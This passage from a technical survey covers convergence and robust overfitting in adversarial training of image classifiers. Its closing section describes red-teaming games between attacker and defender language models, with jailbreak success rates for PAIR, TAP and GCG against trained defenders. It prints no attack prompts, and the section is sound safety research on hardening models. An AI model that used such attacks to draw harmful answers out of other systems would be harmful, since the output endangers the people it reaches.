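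So the shape of the constraints no longer protects adversarial training, because separate maximum-norm budgets form a box and the weights can be confined to a box too. The loss does have extra structure, since each perturbation affects only its own example's term. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) studies a game with a similar separation, in which a team faces several adversaries who do not interact. A simple gradient method finds an approximate equilibrium of that game in time proportional to 1/τ². But the game's payoff is linear in each adversary's choice, whereas a network's loss is not linear in the pixels.

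Separation between examples cannot remove the hardness by itself, because a training set with a single image is already the general problem of one x against one y. If adversarial training is easier than the worst case, the reason must be the losses that networks produce. The hardness proofs use functions built from logic gates, or from polynomials that imitate them, and do not show that a network trained on photographs has a loss of this kind. Minimising a network's ordinary loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually manages it. However, gradient descent on a smooth loss is at least guaranteed to reach a nearly stationary point, while the theorems rule out even that as a general guarantee for descent-ascent.

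### Warm starts and feedback control

Newer methods make stronger assumptions about the problem or change the dynamics. *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (Lu and Wang, 2025) takes the first approach and allows complicated constraints on the inner maximisation, such as the intersections of ellipsoids that motivated SSDS. The method keeps the previous y, improves it until it is close enough to the worst case, and then updates x. This combines the stored perturbations of SSDS with the inner loop of standard adversarial training.

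Lu and Wang guarantee an approximate stationary point of the robust loss under a local Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition. Roughly, wherever the loss is slightly below its maximum over y, its slope in y must be at least a fixed multiple of a power of the gap. A local maximum slightly below the global one violates this, because the slope there is zero while the gap is positive. Mądry and colleagues found many nearly equal local maxima in image classifiers, which therefore probably violate the condition. The range of losses in which it must hold may shrink as x approaches a stationary point, but that helps only late in the optimization. Lu and Wang describe their numerical results as preliminary.

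Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, borrow from control theory. They differentiate the descent-ascent flow, which gives an equation for the velocity v of all the parameters together, and add a feedback term that acts as friction. In its simplest form, with J the Jacobian of the flow and k the strength of the friction, the equation is

$$\dot v=(J-kI)\,v$$

The velocity v provably decays exponentially if the friction coefficient k is more than twice a bound on the second derivatives, whatever the function looks like. But once friction acts, the velocity no longer equals the gradient field, so parameters can stop moving where the gradients are not zero. For example, if f = xy, k = 3, and the velocity starts out equal to the gradient field, the system comes to rest at 95% of its initial distance from the saddle point. Stronger friction stops it even earlier.

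The tests used a discrete algorithm. It reached the equilibrium of Dirac-GAN, a toy problem, but the theorem does not explain that success. The other tests also used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. These tests covered simple two-dimensional distributions and image synthesis with StyleGAN2-ada. Luo and colleagues do not list a robust classifier among their tests.

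### Cycles in real training runs

In 2020, Hsieh and colleagues called it an open question whether attracting cycles occur in large-scale training, such as that of generative networks. For robust classifiers, the closest case among the experiments described so far is Balcan and colleagues' linear digit classifier, whose weights kept changing sharply when it was trained for several steps on each attack.

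Two observations on networks give weak evidence that training settles rather than cycles. The loss on attacked images fell steadily in the runs of Mądry and colleagues, and the perturbation that Esfandiari and colleagues tracked for one image stopped changing after about 300 epochs. But the loss can also fall because the weights are moving faster than the attack, and one image's perturbation is little evidence about the other 49,999. A shrinking learning rate would also make a slow cycle look like convergence. A better test would hold the learning rate fixed, measure how far apart the weights are at different epochs, and evaluate each checkpoint with a fresh strong attack.

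Standard adversarial training has less opportunity to cycle this way because only the weights carry over from one update to the next. If the attack is nearly exact and the loss is smooth, the weights follow a descent method on the robust loss, and Jin and colleagues prove that such a method approaches stationary points instead of cycling. The rotating examples depend on both weights and perturbations carrying over, as they do in SSDS and SGDA, so a search for cycles should begin with those two methods.

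## Conditions under which guarantees return

The hardness results apply to losses without special structure. Under extra assumptions, gradient methods have guarantees, even when the loss is not convex in the weights. Most of these assumptions restrict how the loss depends on the perturbation, so that gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum.

### A loss that is concave in the perturbation

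In *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) studied descent-ascent with a fast attacker for losses that are concave in the perturbation u but can have any smooth shape in the weights w. They proved that the method finds weights at which the robust loss φ is nearly stationary, meaning that its gradient has length at most τ.

The strongest results require the loss to be strongly concave in u, meaning that it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction of u. The worst perturbation is then unique, so φ is differentiable and the ties that invalidate the corollary to Danskin's theorem cannot occur. The condition number is κ = ℓ/μ, where ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradients.

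The proof tracks the gap between the attacker's current perturbation and the worst one. When the weights move, the worst perturbation moves at most κ times as far, and an ascent step of size 1/ℓ closes roughly a fraction 1/κ of the remaining gap. With κ = 100, the worst perturbation can move 100 times as far as the weights, while each ascent step closes about 1% of the gap, so the gap can reach about 10,000 times the length of one weight step. To keep the resulting gradient error small, descent-ascent needs the step-size ratio of order κ² mentioned earlier.

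If the loss is only concave, several perturbations can be equally bad and φ can have kinks. Lin and colleagues then guarantee weights close to a point where φ has a small subgradient, but this takes many more steps. The table gives the number of gradient computations up to constants, together with the rates for a weaker condition that replaces concavity:

| Assumption on the loss in u | Exact gradients | Minibatch gradients | Ratio of step sizes, exact gradients |
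|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ²/τ² | κ³/τ⁴ | κ² |
| Concave | 1/τ⁶ | 1/τ⁸ | 1/τ⁴ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | κ²/τ² | κ⁴/τ⁴ | κ² |

With exact gradients, making τ ten times smaller takes 100 times as many computations under strong concavity and a million times as many under concavity alone. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) extends the analysis to losses with kinks, for which the number of computations grows roughly as 1/τ⁶ under strong concavity and 1/τ⁸ under concavity alone.

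The guarantee is weaker than convergence. The run reaches a nearly stationary point at some step, but not necessarily the last, and the perturbations may still be changing a lot at that step. A stationary point also need not be a good classifier. Lin and colleagues remark that every stationary point of φ corresponds to a robust classifier, but the earlier model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ is a counterexample. At w = (0, 0), the gradient in the weights is zero for every perturbation, so φ is stationary, yet the model outputs zero for every input. Finding the global minimum of φ remains NP-hard in general.

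Lin and colleagues also give robust training of neural networks as an example of a nonconvex-concave problem. The inner problem is generally not concave for a network, though, and it is not concave even for logistic regression.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Concavity is more than gradient ascent needs. It is enough that the slope in u is large wherever the loss is well below its maximum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition makes this precise:

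$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_u L(w,u)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(\varphi(w)-L(w,u)\big)\qquad\text{for all }u$$

If the slope is zero, the left side is zero, so the loss must already be at its global maximum. A loss can satisfy this condition without being concave. For example, −u² − 3 sin²u curves upwards around u = π/2, but its slope vanishes only at u = 0, and it satisfies the condition with μ = 0.17. The condition also allows several perturbations to attain the maximum. This condition is the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition that Lu and Wang use, with the exponent fixed at one half.

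For this class of problems, Ha determined exactly how the number of steps depends on κ and τ when the ratio of step sizes is fixed. The rates in the table are the best possible for stochastic descent-ascent with step sizes that are set in advance and never increase, even if one tunes the ratio and the step sizes with full knowledge of the problem. Very small step sizes for the weights make progress slow where the loss falls slowly, while with large step sizes for the attacker, noise in its gradient disturbs the weights' updates. Simultaneous and alternating updates have the same limit.

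Smoothed-AGDA, a variant that also pulls the weights towards a slowly moving average of their past values, converges faster. It needs on the order of κ/τ² steps with exact gradients and κ²/τ⁴ with noisy ones, up to logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, that is about 100 times fewer steps with exact gradients and 10,000 times fewer with noisy ones. The slow rates of SGDA are therefore partly due to the algorithm.

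Image classifiers probably violate this version of the condition too, because of their many separate local maxima. Ha's analysis also places no bound on u, so the attacker can always raise the logistic loss by increasing u, and the loss has no maximum.

### Penalising the size of the perturbation

One can also change the problem so that it satisfies the assumption. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the budget with a penalty:

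$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_u\big\{L(w,u)-v\|u\|^2\big\}\Big]$$

Here ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of u. SSDS has the same penalty term if its budget limits ‖u‖², but it fixes the budget and lets the multiplier v adjust, whereas Sinha and colleagues fix v and let the size of the perturbation adjust.

The penalty adds curvature of −2v in every direction. If the curvature of the loss in u never exceeds C, the inner problem is strongly concave when 2v is above C. For logistic loss with weight w, the curvature is w²s(1 − s), which is at most w²/4. With w = 2 this bound is 1, so any v above 0.5 makes the inner problem strongly concave.

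Take w = 2, an input of 1 with label 1, and v = 1. The worst perturbation is u = −0.156, which raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.170. After subtracting the penalty, the maximum is 0.145. This number also gives an upper bound on the loss under any ordinary budget, because for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

$$L(w,u)\;\le\;\max_{u'}\big\{L(w,u')-v\|u'\|^2\big\}+v\varepsilon^2$$

For ε = 0.3, the upper bound is 0.235 and the true worst loss is 0.220. A PGD attack can only give a lower bound on the worst loss. Sinha and colleagues prove a more general version in which the attacker may change some inputs more than others, as long as the average squared size of the changes stays within a limit.

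One training method approximately solves the inner maximisation by gradient ascent before each weight update. If the loss is smooth, the average squared gradient norm of the penalised robust loss falls in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, down to a floor set by the error in the inner solution. This is the same rate as stochastic gradient descent in ordinary non-convex training. It guarantees only an approximate stationary point, unless the loss is also convex in the weights.

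However, v limits the size of the perturbations. At the inner maximum, the gradient of the loss equals 2vu. For logistic loss this gradient is at most |w| in size, and 2v has to exceed w²/4, so the perturbation is always smaller than 4/|w|. The guarantee therefore covers a smaller range of perturbations when the model reacts more sharply to its input. The limit is 2 for w = 2 and 0.2 for w = 20.

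ReLU networks are excluded because their slope jumps at kinks, and no finite penalty makes the inner problem concave where the slope jumps upwards. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

An ELU network trained on MNIST with v of about 0.37 had a strongly concave inner problem for 98% of the training images. It matched or outperformed networks trained with FGSM and PGD against imperceptible attacks, but did worse against large ones. A smaller v allows larger perturbations, but the theorem then no longer applies and the method becomes a heuristic, like FGSM and PGD training.

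Lin and colleagues tested coupled updates on ELU networks using the same penalised problem, so their experiments come close to the setting of their theorem. The attacker's step size was 20 times that of the weights. The baseline used equal step sizes and took 20 attack steps before each weight update, so 20 coupled steps could move the weights about as far as one baseline update. The coupled method reached higher test accuracy in the same time on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ignoring constants, the theory justifies a ratio of 20 only for κ up to about 4.5, and Lin and colleagues do not report κ.

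### Treating layers as time steps

Optimal control offers a different way to speed up the attack. A network with H layers computes x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, w_t) for t = 0 to H − 1, where w_t are the weights of layer t. This is a dynamical system with the layers as time steps, the weights as controls, and the perturbation as a disturbance of the initial state.

Let p be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the perturbation is

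$$\nabla_u L=\Big(\frac{\partial f_0(x+u,w_0)}{\partial u}\Big)^{\!\top}p$$

Control theorists call p a costate, and computing it backwards through the layers is the same as backpropagation. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, and *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), or YOPO, takes advantage of this:

1. Run a full forward-backward pass to compute p.
2. Hold p fixed and update the perturbation n times, recomputing only the first layer.
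3. Repeat both steps m times, then update the weights.

With m = 5 and n = 3, the attack takes 15 steps but needs only five full passes. The steps between full passes use slightly wrong gradients because they hold p fixed, although p should change whenever u does.

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, gave the first convergence analysis of this algorithm. After T weight updates, their bound on the average squared gradient of the robust loss has the form

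$$\frac{A}{\sqrt T}+B\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\ell}\Big)^{mn+1}+C\,(n-1)^2$$

The first term vanishes with longer training. The second comes from stopping the attack after mn steps, and the third from holding p fixed. With n = 1, the third term is zero and the attack is ordinary gradient ascent. A larger n reduces the second term but increases the third, so beyond some point extra steps with p fixed should make training worse. In the paper's MNIST experiments with m = 5 and m = 10, robust accuracy after ten epochs fell quickly once n became too large.

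The bound explains this pattern better than it predicts actual values, because the constant C contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. For ten layers that can each double distances, this factor is about 2 × 10²².

The theorem also assumes smooth activations and a loss that is strongly concave in u. Seidman and colleagues justify the concavity by citing the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues, but the algorithm they analyse has a budget and no penalty. Their proof uses a small gradient in u to indicate that the attack is near its maximum. This works when the worst perturbation lies inside the budget, but when it lies on the boundary, the gradient can remain large even at the maximum.

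### Distributions in place of single points

Some problems lack a saddle point only because each side must commit to a single choice. In the earlier example with L = ½w₁² + 2w₂u + u² and |u| ≤ 1, changing w₂ can lower the loss for any fixed nonzero u. Suppose the attacker instead picks u = 1 or u = −1 with equal probability. Then 2w₂u averages to zero and the expected loss is ½w₁² + 1. The weights (0, 0) minimise this, and at these weights both choices of u give the largest possible loss, 1. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

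If the loss is not convex in the weights, the defender may have to randomise too, by drawing the network's weights from a distribution for each prediction. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium whenever the loss is continuous and both sides choose from closed, bounded sets. The loss need not be convex or concave, because the expected loss is linear in each side's probabilities.

Pinot and colleagues (2020) showed in *Randomization matters* that a version of the adversarial game has no equilibrium when both the classifier and the attacker are deterministic. Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that approximate equilibria always exist when both can randomise.

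Descent-ascent may not find an equilibrium even when a theorem guarantees that one exists. The expected loss is linear in each distribution's probabilities, so descent-ascent on them can circle, as it does for f = xy. In *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics to enforce it*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2023) approximated both distributions with moving particles. Under regularity assumptions, the dynamics converge to approximate equilibria as the number of particles and the running time grow. Each particle on the defender's side is a full set of model parameters, so the method needs a lot of memory and computation for large networks.

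Randomising only the attack is more practical. Against a fixed network, though, the attacker gains nothing by randomising, since an average of losses never exceeds the largest one. The best distribution therefore collapses to a single worst perturbation. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* and prevent the collapse by adding the distribution's entropy, multiplied by λ, to the attacker's objective.

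If the attacker may choose any density over perturbations within the budget, the entropy also makes the attacker's objective strictly concave in that density. The best density is therefore unique, and it is proportional to e^{L/λ}. In the two-weight example at w = (1, 0), this density has the same value at u and −u, so the average gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 0), the same direction that DDi finds.

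Nobody can compute this density exactly for an image with thousands of colour values. In their simplest version, Dong and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution for each image, transform it to stay within the perturbation budget, and fit its parameters by gradient ascent. This fitting problem is not concave in general, and they acknowledge that they cannot reach the global maximum. The perturbations were about as strong as those from repeated PGD runs but more varied, with an average distance between them of 1.95 compared with 1.56.

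Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, let the attacker move the whole data distribution. They penalize the attacker by the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance the inputs must travel to turn one distribution into the other. They represent the attack as a map from each input to its altered version, and update the map and the weights together. On a finite training set, the map amounts to one stored perturbation per image, so the method is SGDA with a penalty instead of a budget.

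On the order of 1/τ² iterations are provably enough to reach a nearly stationary pair of weights and perturbations if the penalised loss is strongly concave in the perturbation or satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For weaker penalties, a similar result holds for a modified method in which the weights are the fast variable, provided the weights and perturbations interact strongly enough. Such a pair may be only a local solution.

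Cheng and colleagues also train a second network to imitate the map, so that it can perturb new images without a search. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, likewise study a game between an attack network and a classifier. Their convergence rates are for a growing number of training examples, and don't establish that gradient training solves the game.

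### Very wide networks

Some guarantees for very wide networks do not assume concavity in the perturbation. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) analyses fully connected ReLU networks with H trainable layers of width m. A projection keeps each layer's weight matrix within R/√m of its random starting value. If m is large enough, the network's output is almost linear in the weights throughout this region, so the loss for any fixed perturbation is almost convex in the weights.

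The argument is easiest to see when the loss is exactly convex in the weights. Let u_k be the perturbations used at step k, and w* the weights in the region with the lowest robust loss. Then

$$L(w_k,u_k)-\varphi(w^*)\;\le\;L(w_k,u_k)-L(w^*,u_k)\;\le\;(w_k-w^*)^\top\nabla_w L(w_k,u_k)$$

The first inequality holds because φ(w*) is the loss under the worst perturbation, which is at least the loss under u_k. The second is the tangent bound for convex functions. The usual distance argument then shows that the average of the right-hand side becomes small over many steps. This reasoning does not require u_k to be the worst perturbation or even a good one. It should therefore also cover the stored perturbations of SGDA, as long as they stay within the budget, although Gao and colleagues prove their theorem for attacks computed from the current weights.

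The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, at least one of the first T steps has a loss on attacked training data within τ of the best robust loss in the region. T is of order R²H²/τ², and the width must be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least of order d², where d is the number of input values. With H = 10, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the first width bound is 10²³ units per layer, ignoring constants. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, a width of order R⁴/τ² is enough, and the projection is unnecessary.

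The region must also contain weights with a low robust loss. Gao and colleagues prove that it does for two-layer networks if R is large enough, under an assumption about the functions that infinitely wide networks can represent. In general, the required R can grow exponentially with the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) presents an analysis meant to avoid this growth and removes the projection for ReLU networks.

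Besides being wider than practical networks, these networks must stay close to their initial weights. A layer of width m starts with a weight matrix of Frobenius norm about √(2m), so for m = 1,000 and R = 1, training can change it by at most about 0.07%. Practical networks usually change far more as they learn useful features.

Gao and colleagues also show that some extra capacity is unavoidable. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A VC dimension of order n log n is enough to fit any labels on any n well-separated points, but fitting them robustly requires at least order nd, where d is the input dimension. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, these are about 540,000 and 154 million, ignoring constants. Real images and labels have structure, however, so an actual dataset may require less.

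The convergence theorem bounds the loss only under the attack used in training, and this is its main limit. An attack that leaves every image unchanged satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem then describes ordinary training. The theorem also covers training with FGSM, where the training loss can be low despite catastrophic overfitting.

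## From a converged training run to a robust classifier

When people call a run of adversarial training "converged", they may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The weights and perturbations have stopped changing. | Distances between checkpoints at a constant learning rate, or a convergence theorem whose premises hold |
| They have stopped at the minimax solution for the training data. | Proof that no allowed perturbation gives a higher loss and that no other weights have a lower robust loss |
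| The network makes few errors under attack on new images. | Strong attacks or certificates, on images that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint |
| The network withstands attacks outside its training budget. | A separate test for each further kind of attack |

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. In the earlier example with f = 0.2xy − cos y, the dynamics stop at one of the two worst values of x. For a network, we usually can't prove that the weights are a minimax solution. The exception is when the robust loss is provably close to zero on the training data. Cross-entropy is never negative, so no other weights could do much better. But even a network that resists nearly every attack on its training images can do badly on new images.

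### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout. They trained a WideResNet for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

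| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network and are noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points at the end.

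Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose by half a point over the same period, so testing on those images alone would not have revealed the robust overfitting. Detecting it requires an attack on held-out images, because a stronger attack on the training images would reveal catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. With a smaller network, this checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, almost matching the 53.3% of the best checkpoint on the test set. Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, without early stopping, all ended with lower robust accuracy. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy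 to 59.8%.

Early stopping also affects comparisons between methods. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, the best checkpoint of plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy dropped to 49.4%. In the SSDS comparison, TRADES was almost 12 points ahead of PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, and the choice of checkpoint may explain part of that gap.

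The perturbation that Esfandiari and colleagues tracked under saddle-point dynamics settled only around epoch 300, far later than the best checkpoint in these experiments. If SSDS overfits in the same way, waiting for the dynamics to settle could reduce robust accuracy.

### The learning rate and the balance of the game

Adversarial training overfits, though ordinary training hardly does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, look for the cause in the game between the attacker and the trainer, meaning the algorithm that updates the weights. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1, robust accuracy levelled off on both training and test images. When they lowered the rate, overfitting began immediately, regardless of the epoch.

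Their explanation uses non-robust features, patterns that help to identify a class but that an attacker can change within the budget. Suppose an attack adds a cat pattern to a training photograph of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. At a high learning rate, the weights move too coarsely to fit many such examples individually. After the learning rate drops, the weights can fit them, and the network learns to classify images with this cat pattern as dogs. That lowers the training loss but creates a weakness on new images. An attacker can now get a test image of a cat classified as a dog by adding more of the cat pattern, which is easy to find when starting from a cat.

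Wang and colleagues tested several consequences of this account:

- They saved attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and showed them to later checkpoints. Without a drop in the learning rate, later networks classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a drop, they classified most of them correctly.
- They added weak non-robust patterns to the training images. Stronger patterns did more damage to test robustness, mainly when the learning rate also dropped.
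- After the drop, successful attacks on test images contained less and less of the pattern of the class that the network wrongly chose, as judged by the network from epoch 60.
- If the network had often mistaken training dogs for cats before the drop, it more often mistook test cats for dogs afterwards. The table of test errors between pairs of classes became more symmetric.

Overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. It was worst with a training budget of about 10/255 and milder with both weaker and stronger attacks. A weak attack adds few non-robust features to memorise, and a very strong one adds more than the model can fit.

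Overfitting can also occur without a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues found it with smoother schedules, and on SVHN it began before any drop. That SVHN run started at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first drop. A low rate therefore seems to matter more than the drop itself.

The "balance" before the drop is not a saddle point either. The robust training loss falls as soon as the steps become smaller, so the earlier weights had not minimised it. After 1,000 epochs, Wang and colleagues' network correctly classified 94.67% of its training images under attack. In this experiment, getting closer to the minimax solution on the training data made the classifier worse on new data.

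Wang and colleagues propose to restore the balance by weakening the trainer or strengthening the attacker. Their method ReBAT keeps a running average of the weights, penalises differences between the predictions of the current and the averaged network, and lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor. ReBAT++ also raises the training budget after the drop. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

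| Training method | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training | Unaltered, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% | 84.67% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 49.89% | 43.83% | 84.94% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 81.91% |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49% | 51.39% | 78.85% |

ReBAT almost completely removes the decline, including on a WideResNet (54.78% at the best checkpoint, 54.80% at the end). It beats PGD by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint, but weight averaging alone accounts for 2.4 of them. It also loses almost three points on unaltered images by the end of training.

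### When the attacker maximises the wrong quantity

A second gap is between the loss and the errors that users care about. The paper behind Cevher's talk on non-zero-sum training, whose first authors are Alexander Robey and Fabian Latorre, starts from the fact that cross-entropy, in suitable units, is an upper bound on the classification error. Minimizing cross-entropy is therefore a sound way for the defender to reduce the error, but an attacker who maximizes it won't necessarily increase the error.

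One of their examples is a linear classifier whose scores for three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the perturbation u may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy has its maximum of 0.97 at u = (0, 0.8), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still predicts the correct class. At u = (0.57, 0.57), the loss is only 0.92, but the third class scores 0.57 and the first 0.43, so the input is misclassified. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy exactly therefore misses an adversarial example.

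This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. An attack can lower that probability by spreading the rest over several wrong classes, without making any of them the most probable. The problem cannot arise with only two classes.

Even an exact saddle point can then give a false sense of security. Suppose there are only two networks and two perturbations, with these probabilities for three classes, the first of which is correct:

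| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 (loss 1.02, correct) | 0.45, 0.54, 0.01 (loss 0.80, wrong) |
| Network 2 | 0.35, 0.325, 0.325 (loss 1.05, correct) | 0.51, 0.48, 0.01 (loss 0.67, correct) |

Network 1 and perturbation A form a saddle point with a loss of 1.02. Switching the perturbation to B would lower the loss to 0.80, while switching to network 2 and keeping A would raise it to 1.05, so the attack and training both stop here. Network 1 makes no errors under A, the perturbation it trained against, but it does make errors under B. Network 2 is robust to both perturbations.

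Maximising cross-entropy can be misleading only when the highest loss for an image is between ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln K for K classes (about 2.30 for ten). Below ln 2, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every perturbation, so the network always classifies the image correctly. Above ln K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K at the highest-loss perturbation, so another class must have a higher probability and the network misclassifies the image. Many images that are hard to classify may fall between these two values.

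### The non-zero-sum formulation

Robey and colleagues give the two sides different objectives. Write z_j for the network's score for class j. The attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, and the defender minimises cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+u^*,y,w)\big],\qquad u^*\in\arg\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[z_j(x+u)-z_y(x+u)\big]$$

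If the largest lead is positive, u* is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within the budget. In the two-network example, this attacker chooses B both times. The defender then compares losses of 0.80 and 0.67 and picks network 2.

Under this formulation, the defender still uses an upper bound, so it does not always pick the better network. If network 2 had the same probabilities under B as under A, its loss would be 1.05 and the defender would pick network 1 again.

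The algorithm, called BETA, runs one gradient attack for each wrong class and keeps the most successful perturbation. With ten steps and the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, that takes about 91 forward-backward passes per weight update, compared with 11 for PGD. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255. APGD in the table is the version of PGD with automatic step sizes that AutoAttack uses:

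| Training method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA networks hardly decline after their best checkpoint. The size of the PGD network's decline is less clear. Its accuracy drops 6.8 points under PGD-10 but only 1.7 under APGD, and its last checkpoint is more accurate under APGD than under PGD-10, even though APGD is normally the stronger attack.

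BETA is also useful for testing robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's estimates in about a fifth of the time.

Defenders of standard training can reply that, with early stopping, ten-step PGD training matches ten-step BETA under APGD (44.36% and 44.32%) with far less computation. They can also point out that the guarantee for the margin attack requires an exact maximum, which gradient steps on a network do not provide, so BETA can get stuck at local maxima just as PGD can.

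Robey and colleagues go further and suggest that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong attack objective. Wang and colleagues' experiments count against this. ReBAT computes its attacks by maximising ordinary cross-entropy, yet it does not overfit, and neither does plain PGD training at a constant learning rate. BETA may work because it is a stronger attacker, which would fit the balance explanation equally well.

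Theorists also disagree about the defender's half of the problem. Some claimed that no convex loss is a reliable surrogate for worst-case classification error, even for linear models, and others have challenged that claim. This uncertainty applies to BETA because its defender still minimises cross-entropy.

### Attacker and defender language models

Recent work on language models also trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a request, harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten version. *Self-RedTeam*, a method from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), makes this a zero-sum game. The paper's theorem states that if a plain refusal earns a reward of zero, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The theorem does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

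Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against the zero-sum form in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, because an attacker that wins whenever the defender loses can succeed by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Robey and colleagues had a different reason for separate objectives, namely that cross-entropy is a poor guide for an attacker.

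Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium, but only for tabular models, which store a separate probability for every answer to every prompt. A penalty for moving away from a reference model makes each side's problem strongly concave in these probabilities. Real language models share weights across prompts, so the argument does not carry over to them, and the paper has no convergence theorem for the training. Training stopped after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first.

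The evidence on convergence is therefore a set of learning curves, which were stable for two versions that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers and erratic for one that learns from numerical scores. Using running averages of past weights helped here too. Without this averaging in the models that generate the training examples, the share of successful attacks on the HarmBench safety test rose from 4.7% to 19.9%.

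For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, attacks aimed directly at the trained defender succeeded at these rates:

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam (zero-sum) | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame (non-zero-sum) | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

PAIR and TAP generate readable prompts, as the attacker did in training. GCG searches for token strings that are usually unreadable, and AdvGame did not train against those. AdvGame's large advantage disappears against GCG, so success against the kind of attack used in training is weak evidence of success against other kinds. The image classifier of Yan and colleagues likewise lost its advantage under a different norm.

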